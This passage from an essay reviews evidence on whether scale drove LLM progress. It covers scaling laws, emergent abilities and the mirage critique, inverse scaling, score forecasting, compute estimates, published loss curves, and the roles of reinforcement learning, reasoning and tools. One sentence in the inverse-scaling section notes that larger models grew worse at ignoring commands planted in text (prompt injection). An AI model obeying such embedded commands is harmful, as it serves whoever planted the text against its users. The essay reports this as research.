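| One pass stays in TC⁰ (Merrill and Sabharwal) | Fixed number of layers, limited precision, no written steps; for shuffles, also that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ | A model that must answer at once fails on long enough series of changes |
| Composition with one layer (Peng and colleagues) | One layer, very long random lists, no written steps | None for current LLMs |
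| Composition with several layers (Chen and colleagues) | As many functions as layers, no written steps, astronomically long prompts | None at realistic lengths |
| Accumulating errors | Constant, independent errors that nobody repairs | Long unchecked work needs very low error rates |
| Diagonal argument (Xu and colleagues) | The truth can be any computable function; the model must answer and has no outside information | No model can answer every possible question |
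| Facts seen once (Kalai and colleagues) | Calibrated pretrained model, facts without a pattern | Pretrained models make up some rare facts |
| Halting problem (Mohsin and colleagues) | The model must answer yes or no every time | No model can predict the behavior of every program |
| Reliability ceiling (Majumdar) | The model has only the prompt to go on | No model can reliably supply what a request leaves open |

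## Experiments in which only scale changes

None of those theorems predicts what the next, larger model will be able to do, and the benchmark records mix the effect of scale with those of other changes. To isolate scale, researchers train a family of models with the same design, mix of text and training recipe, varying only the size and the amount of training. If a larger model in the family reliably does a task that the smaller ones can't, little besides scale could explain it. Such families are therefore the cleanest test of what another tenfold increase in scale does.

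Delphi, a recent family of open models from the Marin Community, ranges from 447 million to 25 billion parameters. Its training compute ranges from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOPs (elementary calculations), a factor of about 33,000. Like most such families, Delphi has only been through pretraining, so researchers can't use it to measure what reasoning training adds. Its models are also far smaller than the leading commercial ones, whose developers rarely publish comparable curves.

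### How the prediction error falls

Researchers measure a model's prediction error by its loss on text it hasn't seen. Each time the model predicts the next token, they take the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token. The loss is the average of these numbers, in units called nats. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 5% would have a loss of about three nats, and one that always gave it 100% would have a loss of zero.

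Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters, on up to 23 billion tokens. They found that the loss *L* followed simple formulas:

- *L* = (*N*₀/*N*)^0.076, if only the number of parameters *N* holds the model back
- *L* = (*D*₀/*D*)^0.095, if only the number of training tokens *D* does
- *L* = (*C*₀/*C*)^0.050, if the training compute *C* is limited and the developer divides it in the best way between size and data

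The constants *N*₀, *D*₀ and *C*₀ depend on details such as the vocabulary and have no deeper meaning. The network's shape, such as its ratio of depth to width, made very little difference.

Under the third formula, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, which is a drop of about 11%. A loss of three nats would fall to 2.67, raising the typical probability of the right token from 5% to about 7%. The next tenfold increase would cut the remaining loss by another 11%. Halving the loss would take about a million times the compute.

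We can't infer from an 11% fall in loss which tasks become possible, because the loss is an average over all kinds of text. Suppose one token in 10,000 is a digit of a sum, and the model guesses it with a one in ten chance of being right. If a larger model learned to add perfectly, that would lower its loss by 0.00023 nats, too little to notice in a curve that drops by 0.33. The whole 11% could also come from better guesses about names and punctuation, with no improvement in arithmetic.

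### Size or data

Kaplan and colleagues recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model about 5.5 times as large but use only 1.8 times as much text. This advice, which turned out to be wrong, encouraged developers to compete on parameter count.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters. They described the loss by

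*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ.

The second term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the third is due to its limited training. *E* is the loss that no model can remove, because even a perfect predictor can't know exactly what somebody will write next. They concluded that size and data should grow at the same rate, so ten times the compute calls for about 3.2 times as much of each. Part of the disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues came from how training ends. The training program normally makes smaller and smaller adjustments to the model towards the end of a run. Kaplan and colleagues used one fixed schedule of adjustments for all their models, which made shorter training look less effective than it is.

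Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule by training a model called Chinchilla. It used about the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, but had only 70 billion parameters and trained on over four times as much text. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks and beat Gopher by more than seven points on MMLU. By the same rule, GPT-3 was much too large for the 300 billion tokens it trained on, so the critics' early lists of failures came from a model that had seen far too little text for its size. This also helps explain why no models with 100 trillion parameters appeared by 2022, as Alexander had expected they would.

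The term *E* also limits how far scaling can lower the loss. If *E* makes up 80% of a model's loss, for example, scaling can lower that loss by at most a fifth. But that fifth could include most of what people care about, since the tokens that take real reasoning to predict are rare and difficult.

Forecasts of the loss itself have become very accurate. Marin Community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the page that accompanies one of the Delphi models, reports a forecast that the group registered in advance for its largest run. The forecast was based on runs with 300 times less compute and came within 0.2% of the actual loss. The accuracy depends on the method, though. *Meta Models* (2026) compares several forecasts for the seven largest Delphi runs. The Delphi team's forecast had an average error of 0.018 nats, while a formula like Hoffmann's, fitted to the smaller runs, was off by 0.149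 nats. At a loss of three nats, an error of 0.149 is nearly half the improvement that Kaplan's law predicts from a tenfold increase in compute.

These results strongly support what Rushing and Gomez-Lavin call the weak scaling hypothesis, that error falls predictably as compute grows. The dispute about limits is over the strong scaling hypothesis, which is about abilities.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

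In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that it couldn't have been predicted by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. They collected dozens of examples. On a test of adding and subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit ones, GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, until the version with 13 billion parameters did clearly better. Google's LaMDA models made the same jump only at 68 billion parameters, so the threshold doesn't depend only on the task.

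Their most relevant example for claims about limits is Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Guessing gets half the answers right, and even the largest GPT-3, given one worked example, did no better than guessing. GPT-3's developers suggested that the design might be at fault, because the model reads only from left to right and learns only to predict the next word. They proposed training a model of similar size that could use the text on both sides of a word. Google's PaLM kept the left-to-right design, but its score rose well above chance when it grew from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters, with about ten times the training compute.

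This is one of the few cases where scale alone overturned a published explanation of a failure. The explanation came from the model's developers, who had good reason to want the model to succeed. They offered it only as a possibility, which is the right way to treat most explanations of chance-level scores.

Some methods also helped only above a certain size. Asking for intermediate steps beat asking for the answer directly only in models with around 100 billion parameters or more. Training on written instructions made a Google model with 8 billion parameters worse at new tasks but improved one with 68 billion. Other researchers soon got the same benefit from much smaller models of a different design, so a threshold in one family of models doesn't show how large a model has to be to benefit.

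### Does the scoring create the jump?

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. If a model gets each digit of a ten-digit answer right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰.

| Chance that each digit is right | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong digits |
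|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 80% | 11% | 2 |
| 90% | 35% | 1 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.1 |

A model whose accuracy per digit improves from 50% to 80% still gets a ten-digit answer wrong almost nine times out of ten. Going from 80% to 99% then raises its success rate on the whole answer from about 11% to about 90%. If the test gives credit only for a perfect answer, the ability seems to appear late and suddenly, even though the number of wrong digits falls steadily. A small test makes the effect worse, because a model with a 0.1% chance of getting each question right will usually score zero on 100 questions.

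Multiple-choice tests can hide progress in a similar way. A model that gives the right option a probability of 20% and a wrong one 35% gets no credit. If the probability of the right option rises to 30%, the model still gets no credit unless the wrong one has fallen below 30%.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on the GPT-3 family with two arithmetic tasks. When they counted how many digits had to change to correct each answer, the sudden jumps became gradual improvements. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. They also reviewed the emergent abilities that others had identified in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks. More than 92% of those abilities appeared under two kinds of scoring, exact match with the right answer and multiple choice.

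Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that as small models got larger, they gave the right answers more probability even while their scores stayed flat. But they thought the lack of partial credit could explain the jumps only in part, because jumps also occur in tasks where the model just has to pick a label. Schaeffer and colleagues reasonably answer that picking the most probable label is itself all-or-nothing. According to Quanta Magazine, other scientists objected that their work doesn't fully dispel the idea of emergence.

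The arithmetic results are convincing, but they don't make strict scoring a mistake. Someone who needs a bank account number has no use for nine correct digits out of ten, so the jump in usefulness is real even if the underlying skill grew slowly. It is also much easier to find a smooth measure after a large model has succeeded than to choose the right one beforehand. Still, the argument weakens any claim that rests on a score near zero, because a model could get that score with no relevant ability or with most of what it needs already in place.

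### Tasks on which larger models did worse

If models improved only slowly with scale, critics could still be wrong in the long run. Tasks on which larger models do worse, which researchers call inverse scaling, would be stronger evidence for the critics. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest to find such tasks, with prizes of up to $100,000. To make sure an entry didn't just exploit a quirk of GPT-3, the organizers also tested it on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind. They received 99 entries and gave 11 of them third prizes of $5,000 each, but no entry met the standard for a first or second prize.

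People find the winning tasks easy. In one, the model must write a quote that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in the word "heavy". Larger models were more likely to continue with "fonder". In another, the model must give the first digit of π after π is redefined as 462. A third negates ordinary questions, such as what a beagle is not a type of. Small models answered these roughly at random, while larger ones tended to choose wrong answers such as "dog".

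McKenzie and colleagues suggest several causes. A larger model has a stronger memory of famous phrases, which can override the instruction. It may imitate common human mistakes in its training text. Worked examples in the prompt can mislead it, even if they are correct. Or the prompt may contain an easier task that resembles the real one, as with the beagle. Some models were worse at repeating a sentence without correcting its spelling after post-training, even though that training was supposed to make them follow instructions.

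The task with the famous quotes fits Marcus's account of LLMs very well, since the model follows the nearest familiar example instead of the rule it was given. But the contest can't show how common such tasks are, because the entrants were looking for them.

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the 11 tasks on PaLM, whose largest version was trained with about five times as much compute as any model in the original contest. Performance kept getting worse with size on only four tasks. On six it fell and then rose again, and on one it improved throughout. Wei and colleagues think that small models can do neither the real task nor an easier one that resembles it, that medium-sized models do the easier one and so give the wrong answer, and that large models can ignore it.

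A rising curve didn't mean that PaLM had solved the task. On several of the six tasks, the largest model still did no better than the smallest, or scored close to chance. A single worked example in the prompt stopped the decline on the remaining four. Adding written reasoning made models of every size nearly perfect on one of the logic tasks. Some failures that looked like effects of size therefore depended on the prompt.

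GPT-4 was nearly perfect on the same logic task even without such help, but it did worse than every GPT-3 model on the famous quotes. On prompt injection, where a text contains a command that the model should ignore, models improved up to about 10²¹ FLOPs and then got worse, apparently because they had become better at following commands. This is the reverse of the pattern on the U-shaped tasks. Neither side can safely extrapolate from small models, whether performance is improving or declining with scale.

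### Shorter answers

Hakim (April 2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, looked for the same effect in standard benchmarks by running 31 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters on 1,485 problems. On 115 of these (7.7%), models with up to 10 billion parameters did better on average than those with at least 70 billion.

Hakim suspected that the large models were getting problems wrong because their answers were too long. He reran the 115 problems on three small and four large models, with an instruction to keep answers short, for example under 50 words in mathematics. The large models' accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5%, while the small models' accuracy fell by 3.1 points. This cut the small models' lead from 44.2 points to 14.8, and the large models overtook them on two of the five benchmarks. The instruction didn't help on a reading test that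 requires connecting several sentences.

The reversals are weak evidence because those two benchmarks contributed only 13 and 11 problems. Hakim also chose problems on which large models did badly. As with the re-run failure lists, almost any new wording might have corrected some of their errors, and he had no neutral rewording for comparison. But the same selection favored the small models, and they lost very little when the prompt changed, so selection is probably not the main reason the large models improved. Hakim acknowledges that he chose the large models partly because they often rambled, so the two-thirds reduction in the gap is an upper estimate.

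His models also came from different families with different post-training, so they differed in more than size. He mentions that human raters rewarding long answers during post-training may be one cause. If so, these failures come from a tendency that a developer could change, and they don't show that size itself does harm.

### Predicting task scores from smaller models

If researchers could predict a large model's task scores from those of small models, they could check a claim about its limits before anyone paid to train it. A common approach first predicts the loss and then uses it to predict the score. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier project that had used this approach. Scores improved smoothly and predictably with scale on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, scores got worse, changed direction, jumped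 suddenly, showed no trend, or were too noisy to use.

Small changes in the set-up also mattered. One project found an irregular curve on a commonsense test, while another, which used a different number of answer choices, found a clean one. Lourie and colleagues don't think prediction is impossible and suggest that better techniques may overcome some of these problems. Their results came from fairly small models, on which noise and scores near chance are especially common.

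Later methods have predicted scores on popular benchmarks more accurately. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple predicted accuracy directly from compute, without predicting loss first. With a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, the logarithm of accuracy followed a simple power law, which gave better forecasts than the two-step method. They tested it on models with up to 17 billion parameters. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that learns to continue other models' score curves. The network's average error on 66 tasks was about two percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a standard S-shaped curve.

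Neither method works when all the small models score near zero on a hard test. In the Delphi family, accuracy stays near chance below about 10²¹ FLOPs even though the probabilities of the right answers are already improving. In November 2026, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues got around this in *Hinted Scaling Laws* by making the test easier in small steps. They showed the model part of a worked solution, or all of it with some of the words hidden. Nearly all the Delphi models solved more than 7% of the GSM8K word problems when half the solution's words were visible, whereas without hints their scores were close to zero up to 10²² FLOPs.

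More help and more compute had similar effects, so van Adrichem and colleagues could describe both with one S-shaped curve. Leaving out adjustments for its lowest and highest values, the accuracy is

1/(1 + exp(−(*aC* + *bH* + *c*))),

where *C* is the logarithm of the training compute, *H* is the amount of help, and *a*, *b* and *c* are numbers fitted to the small models. Setting *H* to zero then gives a forecast for a larger model without hints.

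Their best Delphi forecast used a different kind of hint, in which a stronger model that could see the solution influenced the choice of each token. From models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOPs, they predicted the GSM8K score of the model trained with 10²³ FLOPs to within three percentage points of the actual 25.9%. A standard forecast from the same smaller models was 13 points too low, and adding models trained with up to 10²² FLOPs hardly improved it. Across several families and three benchmarks, hints reduced the median forecast error from 21 points to 4.3. In one case, the standard method predicted nearly 100% on a mathematics competition for a model that scored 12%.

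The good Delphi result also required training most of the models several times from different random starting points. With only one run at each size, the average error of such forecasts rose from 3.3 points to 10.2. Companies usually train their largest models only once, so some of the difference between two generations may be luck. Unlike the Delphi team's forecast of the loss, these forecasts were made after the models had been scored.

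A critic who believes that scale won't fix a particular failure could test that with this method. If larger models need less and less help with the task, more scale will probably solve it. If the amount of help stays the same, the critic has much better evidence than a list of wrong answers. But van Adrichem and colleagues excluded from their main comparison any benchmark on which every model in a family scored zero, because the right forecast there is trivial. Claims about limits are usually about such cases, and nobody has yet shown that the method can distinguish tasks that will soon become possible from those that won't.

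## How much of the progress came from scale

Commercial models don't come in controlled families like Delphi. A new model usually differs from the last in its network, training text, training methods, inference compute and tools, so it is hard to tell which change removed a limit.

Epoch AI had this problem when it examined whether AI progress had accelerated. Progress on most of its metrics sped up around the time reasoning models appeared. But within the same few months, companies also began to use more inference compute and rely more on reinforcement learning, the kind of training that produced reasoning models.

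### How much compute the models used

Training a language model takes about six floating-point operations (FLOPs) per parameter for each training token. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, therefore took about 3 × 10²³ FLOPs. OpenAI hasn't published enough to repeat this calculation for later models, but according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), the company used around 100 times as much compute for each whole-numbered GPT as for the one before, until GPT-5. By that rule, GPT-2 took about 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs and GPT-4 about 3 × 10²⁵. A common outside estimate for GPT-4 is 2 × 10²⁵.

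Growth in training compute then slowed. Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that most leading models since GPT-4, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had used less than three times GPT-4's compute. Some companies trained much larger models, but these were not clearly better than the best rival models.

In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models released that year had been trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOPs, and some with considerably less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The models below that threshold included some that had pushed the frontier forward. The figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, as backslashN pointed out on LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026).

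McCandlish said that outsiders had generally guessed too high. One of them, Vladimir Nesov, replied to backslashN that he had estimated about 3 × 10²⁶ for the Opus 4 models but now used a figure a quarter as large. He also pointed out that the word "most" allows for larger models, such as Fable.

| Model | Training compute in FLOPs | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | About 3 × 10²¹ | A hundredth of GPT-3 |
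| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10²³ | Published size and data |
| GPT-4 (2023) | About 2 × 10²⁵ | Outside estimate |
| GPT-4.5 (2025) | Perhaps 2 × 10²⁶ | Assumes that half a version number means a factor of ten |
| o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | Under about 6 × 10²⁵ | Less than three times GPT-4 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | Probably less than GPT-4.5 | Outside estimate |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | Under 10²⁶ | McCandlish's statement |
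| Claude Fable 5 (2026) | Perhaps 3 × 10²⁶ | Nesov's working assumption |

Training compute grew by almost four orders of magnitude between GPT-2 and GPT-4, and over the same years models stopped failing the examples on early lists of their failures. A Claude model trained with just under 10²⁶ operations used only about five times as much compute as GPT-4. Yet between 2023 and 2026 models went from failing nearly all of ARC-AGI-1 to scoring near its maximum, and from five-block planning problems to ones with hundreds of blocks. Scale is a plausible main cause of the earlier progress, but a poor explanation for most of the later progress unless "scale" includes more than the size of the training run.

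### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 after its largest training run up to then, which included no reasoning training. GPT-5 followed in August and did better than GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, such as coding and search, though it probably used less training compute.

Epoch AI explains this by what each kind of training cost at the time. Until about September 2024, companies typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Then the methods behind reasoning models made tripling post-training at least as useful as tripling pretraining. A company spending $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training would therefore choose to triple post-training, which would cost another $4 million rather than another $400 million.

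Epoch AI roughly estimates that the new methods let developers cut pretraining compute by a factor of ten without losing performance. In the example, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training would match the $202 million model. Epoch AI based its estimate on limited data, and the factor varies between benchmarks.

OpenAI could in principle have given GPT-4.5 the same post-training. But reinforcement learning takes a lot of experimentation, which is slower and more expensive on a large model, and it needs problems that take time to design. Anthropic's models were ahead at coding and customers were waiting, so OpenAI worked with a smaller model. Epoch AI expected the saving to be temporary. If post-training starts at a hundredth of the cost of pretraining, two tenfold increases would make their costs equal, and then tripling post-training would double the cost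 of the whole run.

For critics such as Marcus, GPT-4.5 was what they had been predicting: an enormous and expensive model that was only somewhat better than the last one. Optimists replied that OpenAI had simply found something cheaper to scale. Figures published in December 2026 help to judge between them. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 scaling laws, compared the pretraining loss of several models with their scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the numbers:

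| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

GPT-4.5 scored ten points more than GPT-4o. That is a substantial gain, since the best score on Epoch's own index has lately risen by about 14 points a year, and the claim that bigger pretraining runs had stopped helping looks wrong. Some of the gain may have come from better post-training, though, since a year of work separates the two models. But o3 scored 22 points more than GPT-4o with practically no change in loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) presents this comparison as evidence of how much reinforcement learning contributed.

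So the critics were right that another tenfold increase in pretraining wasn't worth the money in 2025. But this is a much weaker claim than saying that such an increase can't remove the models' failures.

### Better text or better networks?

Reinforcement learning can't be the whole explanation, because pretraining itself became more efficient. A 2025 model needs much less compute than a 2019 model to reach the same score. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) examines whether this gain came from better training text or better model design.

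For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe and a public text collection that were state of the art. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo 2, an open model with many small improvements to the network and the training procedure. The earliest text collection was OpenWebText, about nine billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The latest collections draw on the whole web, and their makers train a separate program to pick out text that improves a model.

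Patel and Han then trained small models on combinations of old and new recipes with old and new text. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice, because comparing them by loss would have favored models trained on the same kind of text as the test. They asked how much compute the 2019 combination would have needed to reach the same score.

At 10¹⁹ FLOPs, the newer text improved results as much as using 12.0 times the compute, and the newer recipes as much as using 3.7 times. The two improvements hardly depended on each other, and a statistical model that added their effects accounted for 88% of the variation in scores. If they are independent, the combined gain is about 12.0 × 3.7, or 44-fold in six years, which is slightly less than doubling every year.

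From GPT-2 to the leading models of early 2025, training compute grew up to about 20,000-fold. Gains from compute and efficiency multiply, so their shares of the total can be compared using logarithms. By that measure, compute accounts for nearly three-quarters of the pretraining progress and efficiency for the rest. This crude calculation suggests that the people who credited scale for the early progress were mostly right about pretraining.

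The main reason for caution is that 10¹⁹ FLOPs is only about a thirty-thousandth of what GPT-3 used. Patel and Han think their result may understate the importance of model design. Much of the research on networks aimed to keep large training runs from becoming unstable or running out of memory, and an experiment with tiny models can't measure the benefit of that. Careful selection of text may also matter less for a large model, which has room to learn from mediocre text too. They didn't test synthetic data (training text written by other models), though the companies use a lot of it.

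Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a more basic difficulty, which is that some improvements help large models much more than small ones. His example, with invented numbers, is a mixture of experts, a network that uses only some of its parts for each token. It might save 10% of the compute at 10²⁰ FLOPs but be equivalent to four times the compute at 10²⁵. A company that adopts the design before scaling up would credit it with a factor of 1.1, while one that scales up first would credit it with a factor of four. Both calculations are correct, so there is no unique answer to how much of the total came from scale.

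Some evidence from larger models supports the conclusion about text. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a post on the forum GreaterWrong, compares three model families on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending for a short description. It finds that DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched two families from 2023 using roughly a tenth of their compute. Gopher followed older advice about model size, which should have put it at a disadvantage, so better training text is a likely explanation.

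*My picture of the present in AI* guesses that algorithmic progress makes up perhaps 60% to 80% of current overall AI progress, and that more compute and more spending on data make up the rest. McCandlish also credits improved algorithms with much of the recent gain, according to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026). These statements don't contradict the calculation above, because they cover different years and include post-training.

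### The laboratories' loss curves

Until late 2026, nobody outside the AI companies knew how well their pretraining was going. Then Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published an essay called *Perplexity and intelligence*, which gave the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. He wanted the companies to use loss as a shared measure for deciding when to slow down. OpenAI had tested all the models on the same text, taken from its own code and kept out of training.

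The loss curve is nearly flat for years and then drops. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that GPT-5.2 has only slightly lower loss than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. GPT-5.5 has about the same loss as GPT-4.5. The improvement starts with GPT-5.3 and continues through GPT-6.2. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

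A loss of 0.90 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 41%. That would rise to about 42% in a year at the old rate, and to about 48% at the new rate.

The period when OpenAI's base models were getting only slightly better at predicting code is the most useful one for the dispute about limits, because models from that period beat both disguised Blocksworld and ARC-AGI-1. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, with GPT-4.5 as the exception.

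Some of the flatness may be an artifact of a change in how OpenAI divides text into tokens. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, it roughly doubled the vocabulary. With a larger vocabulary, the same text makes fewer, longer tokens, each harder to predict. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, the change would have hidden a real improvement. The philosopher Toby Ord has questioned the curve's shape more generally, and OpenAI admits that it used only a small amount of test text.

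The sudden drop has a fairly ordinary explanation too. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then solved the problem around March 2026 and could apply two years of accumulated research and a large stock of new chips at once. If so, the steep part of the line is mostly catching up, and extending it would be a mistake. gw doesn't claim to know that this is right, only that METR should have treated it as the default explanation. That seems reasonable, since the steep part covers only a few models over less than a year.

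Anthropic replied with its own curve on December 4, 2026, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The loss on that curve also falls over time. Each company uses its own test text and units, so readers can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights. The lowest point on Anthropic's curve is for a model that the company uses internally and hasn't released.

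### What loss can tell us about compute

Neither curve shows how much compute went into each model, and estimates based on scaling laws vary widely with the assumptions. Under the 2020 law, lowering the loss from 0.90 to 0.744, which is one year's fall at the new rate, would take about 45 times the compute. But if GPT-4.5 used ten times as much compute as its predecessors, that increase lowered the loss by only about 0.026. If every tenfold increase had the same effect, the fall from 0.90 to 0.744 would take six of them, or a million times the compute.

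Nobody had a million times the compute, so either the newer models benefited from much better text and methods, or GPT-4.5 was an unusually inefficient run, and probably both are true. More code in the training text would also lower the loss on OpenAI's test, which consists of code, without making the model better at everything else. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, correctly takes the figures as proof that pretraining still improves, but he would like to see the same plot with training FLOPs on the horizontal axis, which would show far more about the effect of scale.

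For Anthropic, Nesov guesses from the published loss of Claude Opus 5.5 that new pretraining methods became available in 2026 that help about as much as tripling the compute. He also suspects that both companies continue to pretrain existing models instead of always starting again, which would make it unclear where one training run ends and the next begins.

Loss is also a poor guide to capability, at least in one direction. In Kaplan's view, a model with a low loss will be reasonably capable, but a model with a higher loss may be even more capable, as o3 was compared with GPT-4.5.

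### What reinforcement learning, reasoning and tools each added

The GPT-4o and o3 models in the table differ in reinforcement learning and in how long they reason, and the effects of these two differences are hard to separate. Reinforcement learning teaches the model to use a long chain of steps well, and the long chain lets it do calculations that don't fit into one pass through the network.

A comparison between companies gives some evidence about the role of training. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), nostalgebraist points out that the capability index began rising about twice as fast in the second half of 2024, almost entirely because of OpenAI's models. Anthropic's rate of improvement also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. He suggests that both companies got the same one-time boost from large-scale reinforcement learning, and Anthropic got it later. An industry-wide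 cause, such as better chips, should have sped up both companies at the same time. But we don't know when Anthropic scaled up its reinforcement learning, and others attribute its acceleration to AI agents that help with the research.

The gains from reinforcement learning also seem to depend on what the companies train for. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, where a model has five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. A single straight line fitted the whole period best. Epoch AI suggests this may be because recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on this kind of set-up. This is only one index, but the result fits LeCun's complaint that developers improve the models where they train them and leave gaps elsewhere.

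On ARC-AGI-1, o3 gained about five points for each tenfold increase in computing power between its two runs. Both runs used the same model with the same training, so extra inference compute does help by itself. But the 75.7% it scored in the lower-compute run matters more. GPT-4o couldn't have reached that score by writing longer answers, since it had never learned to make much use of them. Most of what reasoning models can do seems to need both the training and the extra reasoning steps.

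Tools solve a different kind of problem. With a program to move the discs, the length of a Tower of Hanoi puzzle no longer matters, and a search engine supplies newer facts that training on old text can't. GPT-5.6's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games rose sharply when it used its own programs, though its parameters didn't change. Tools are therefore the clearest example of an improvement that isn't scale in any sense. But they explain only part of the record, because the planning results with hundreds of blocks and the early successes of o1 came from models without tools.

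### Do the additions vindicate the skeptics?

Marcus has long said that pure LLMs would not be enough and would need something added to them. Companies did add to them, and models overcame many earlier limits around the same time. ARC-AGI-1 stayed hard for LLMs without reasoning until at least March 2026. On one reading, then, the skeptics were right, though the industry didn't admit it.

The usual reply is that every one of these systems still has a scaled LLM at its core. Raschka describes pretraining as giving a model its knowledge, post-training as letting the model get at that knowledge, and the surrounding software as letting it apply the knowledge. Writing out reasoning steps helped the models of 2022 only when they had around 100 billion parameters, and nobody has made a reasoning model out of GPT-2. In *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its September 2026 model, OpenAI credited years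 of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together.

Both sides have a point, but they are defending different claims. The skeptics' best-supported claim is that more pretraining of the same kind wouldn't have removed certain failures, such as those on the ARC puzzles. Even this claim has had only limited testing. Companies moved to reinforcement learning because tripling it was about a hundred times cheaper than tripling pretraining, so their move doesn't show that more pretraining wouldn't have worked. GPT-4.5 used somewhat more pretraining and did improve.

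Marcus's claim that models need explicit symbols and rules has held up less well. A reasoning model is a transformer that predicts one token after another, like GPT-3. Reinforcement learning changes which outputs the training rewards, but it puts no rules or logic into the network. o1-preview solved half of the disguised Blocksworld problems without a calculator, a planner or any other symbolic part that Marcus could point to. His claim is much stronger for models that use tools. A model that writes a program and runs it, or that works with a proof checker as Claude did on the Riemann hypothesis, is a hybrid of roughly the kind he said might work.

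In Alexander's cycle, a *bigger* pattern-matcher does the tasks that the last one failed. That describes the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3, but not the step from GPT-4o to o3, which had the same pretraining loss. Optimists could still call o3 bigger by counting compute spent on reinforcement learning and reasoning as scale. This is partly reasonable, because both kinds of compute improve results fairly regularly, and by one estimate that Epoch AI cites, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. But it would then be hard to exclude better text, new methods and outside tools, and if those counted too, no improvement could be evidence against the claim that scale was enough. It seems better to hold people to what "scale" meant when they made the prediction in 2022, which was larger networks, more text and more training compute.

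Epoch AI suggests that a company could use a large model to write training text for a smaller one. The small model would then take little compute to train, but it would be worse without the large one, so it isn't obvious whether to count the large model's compute as well. If such training is common, the modest figures for recent models understate how much scale contributed to them.

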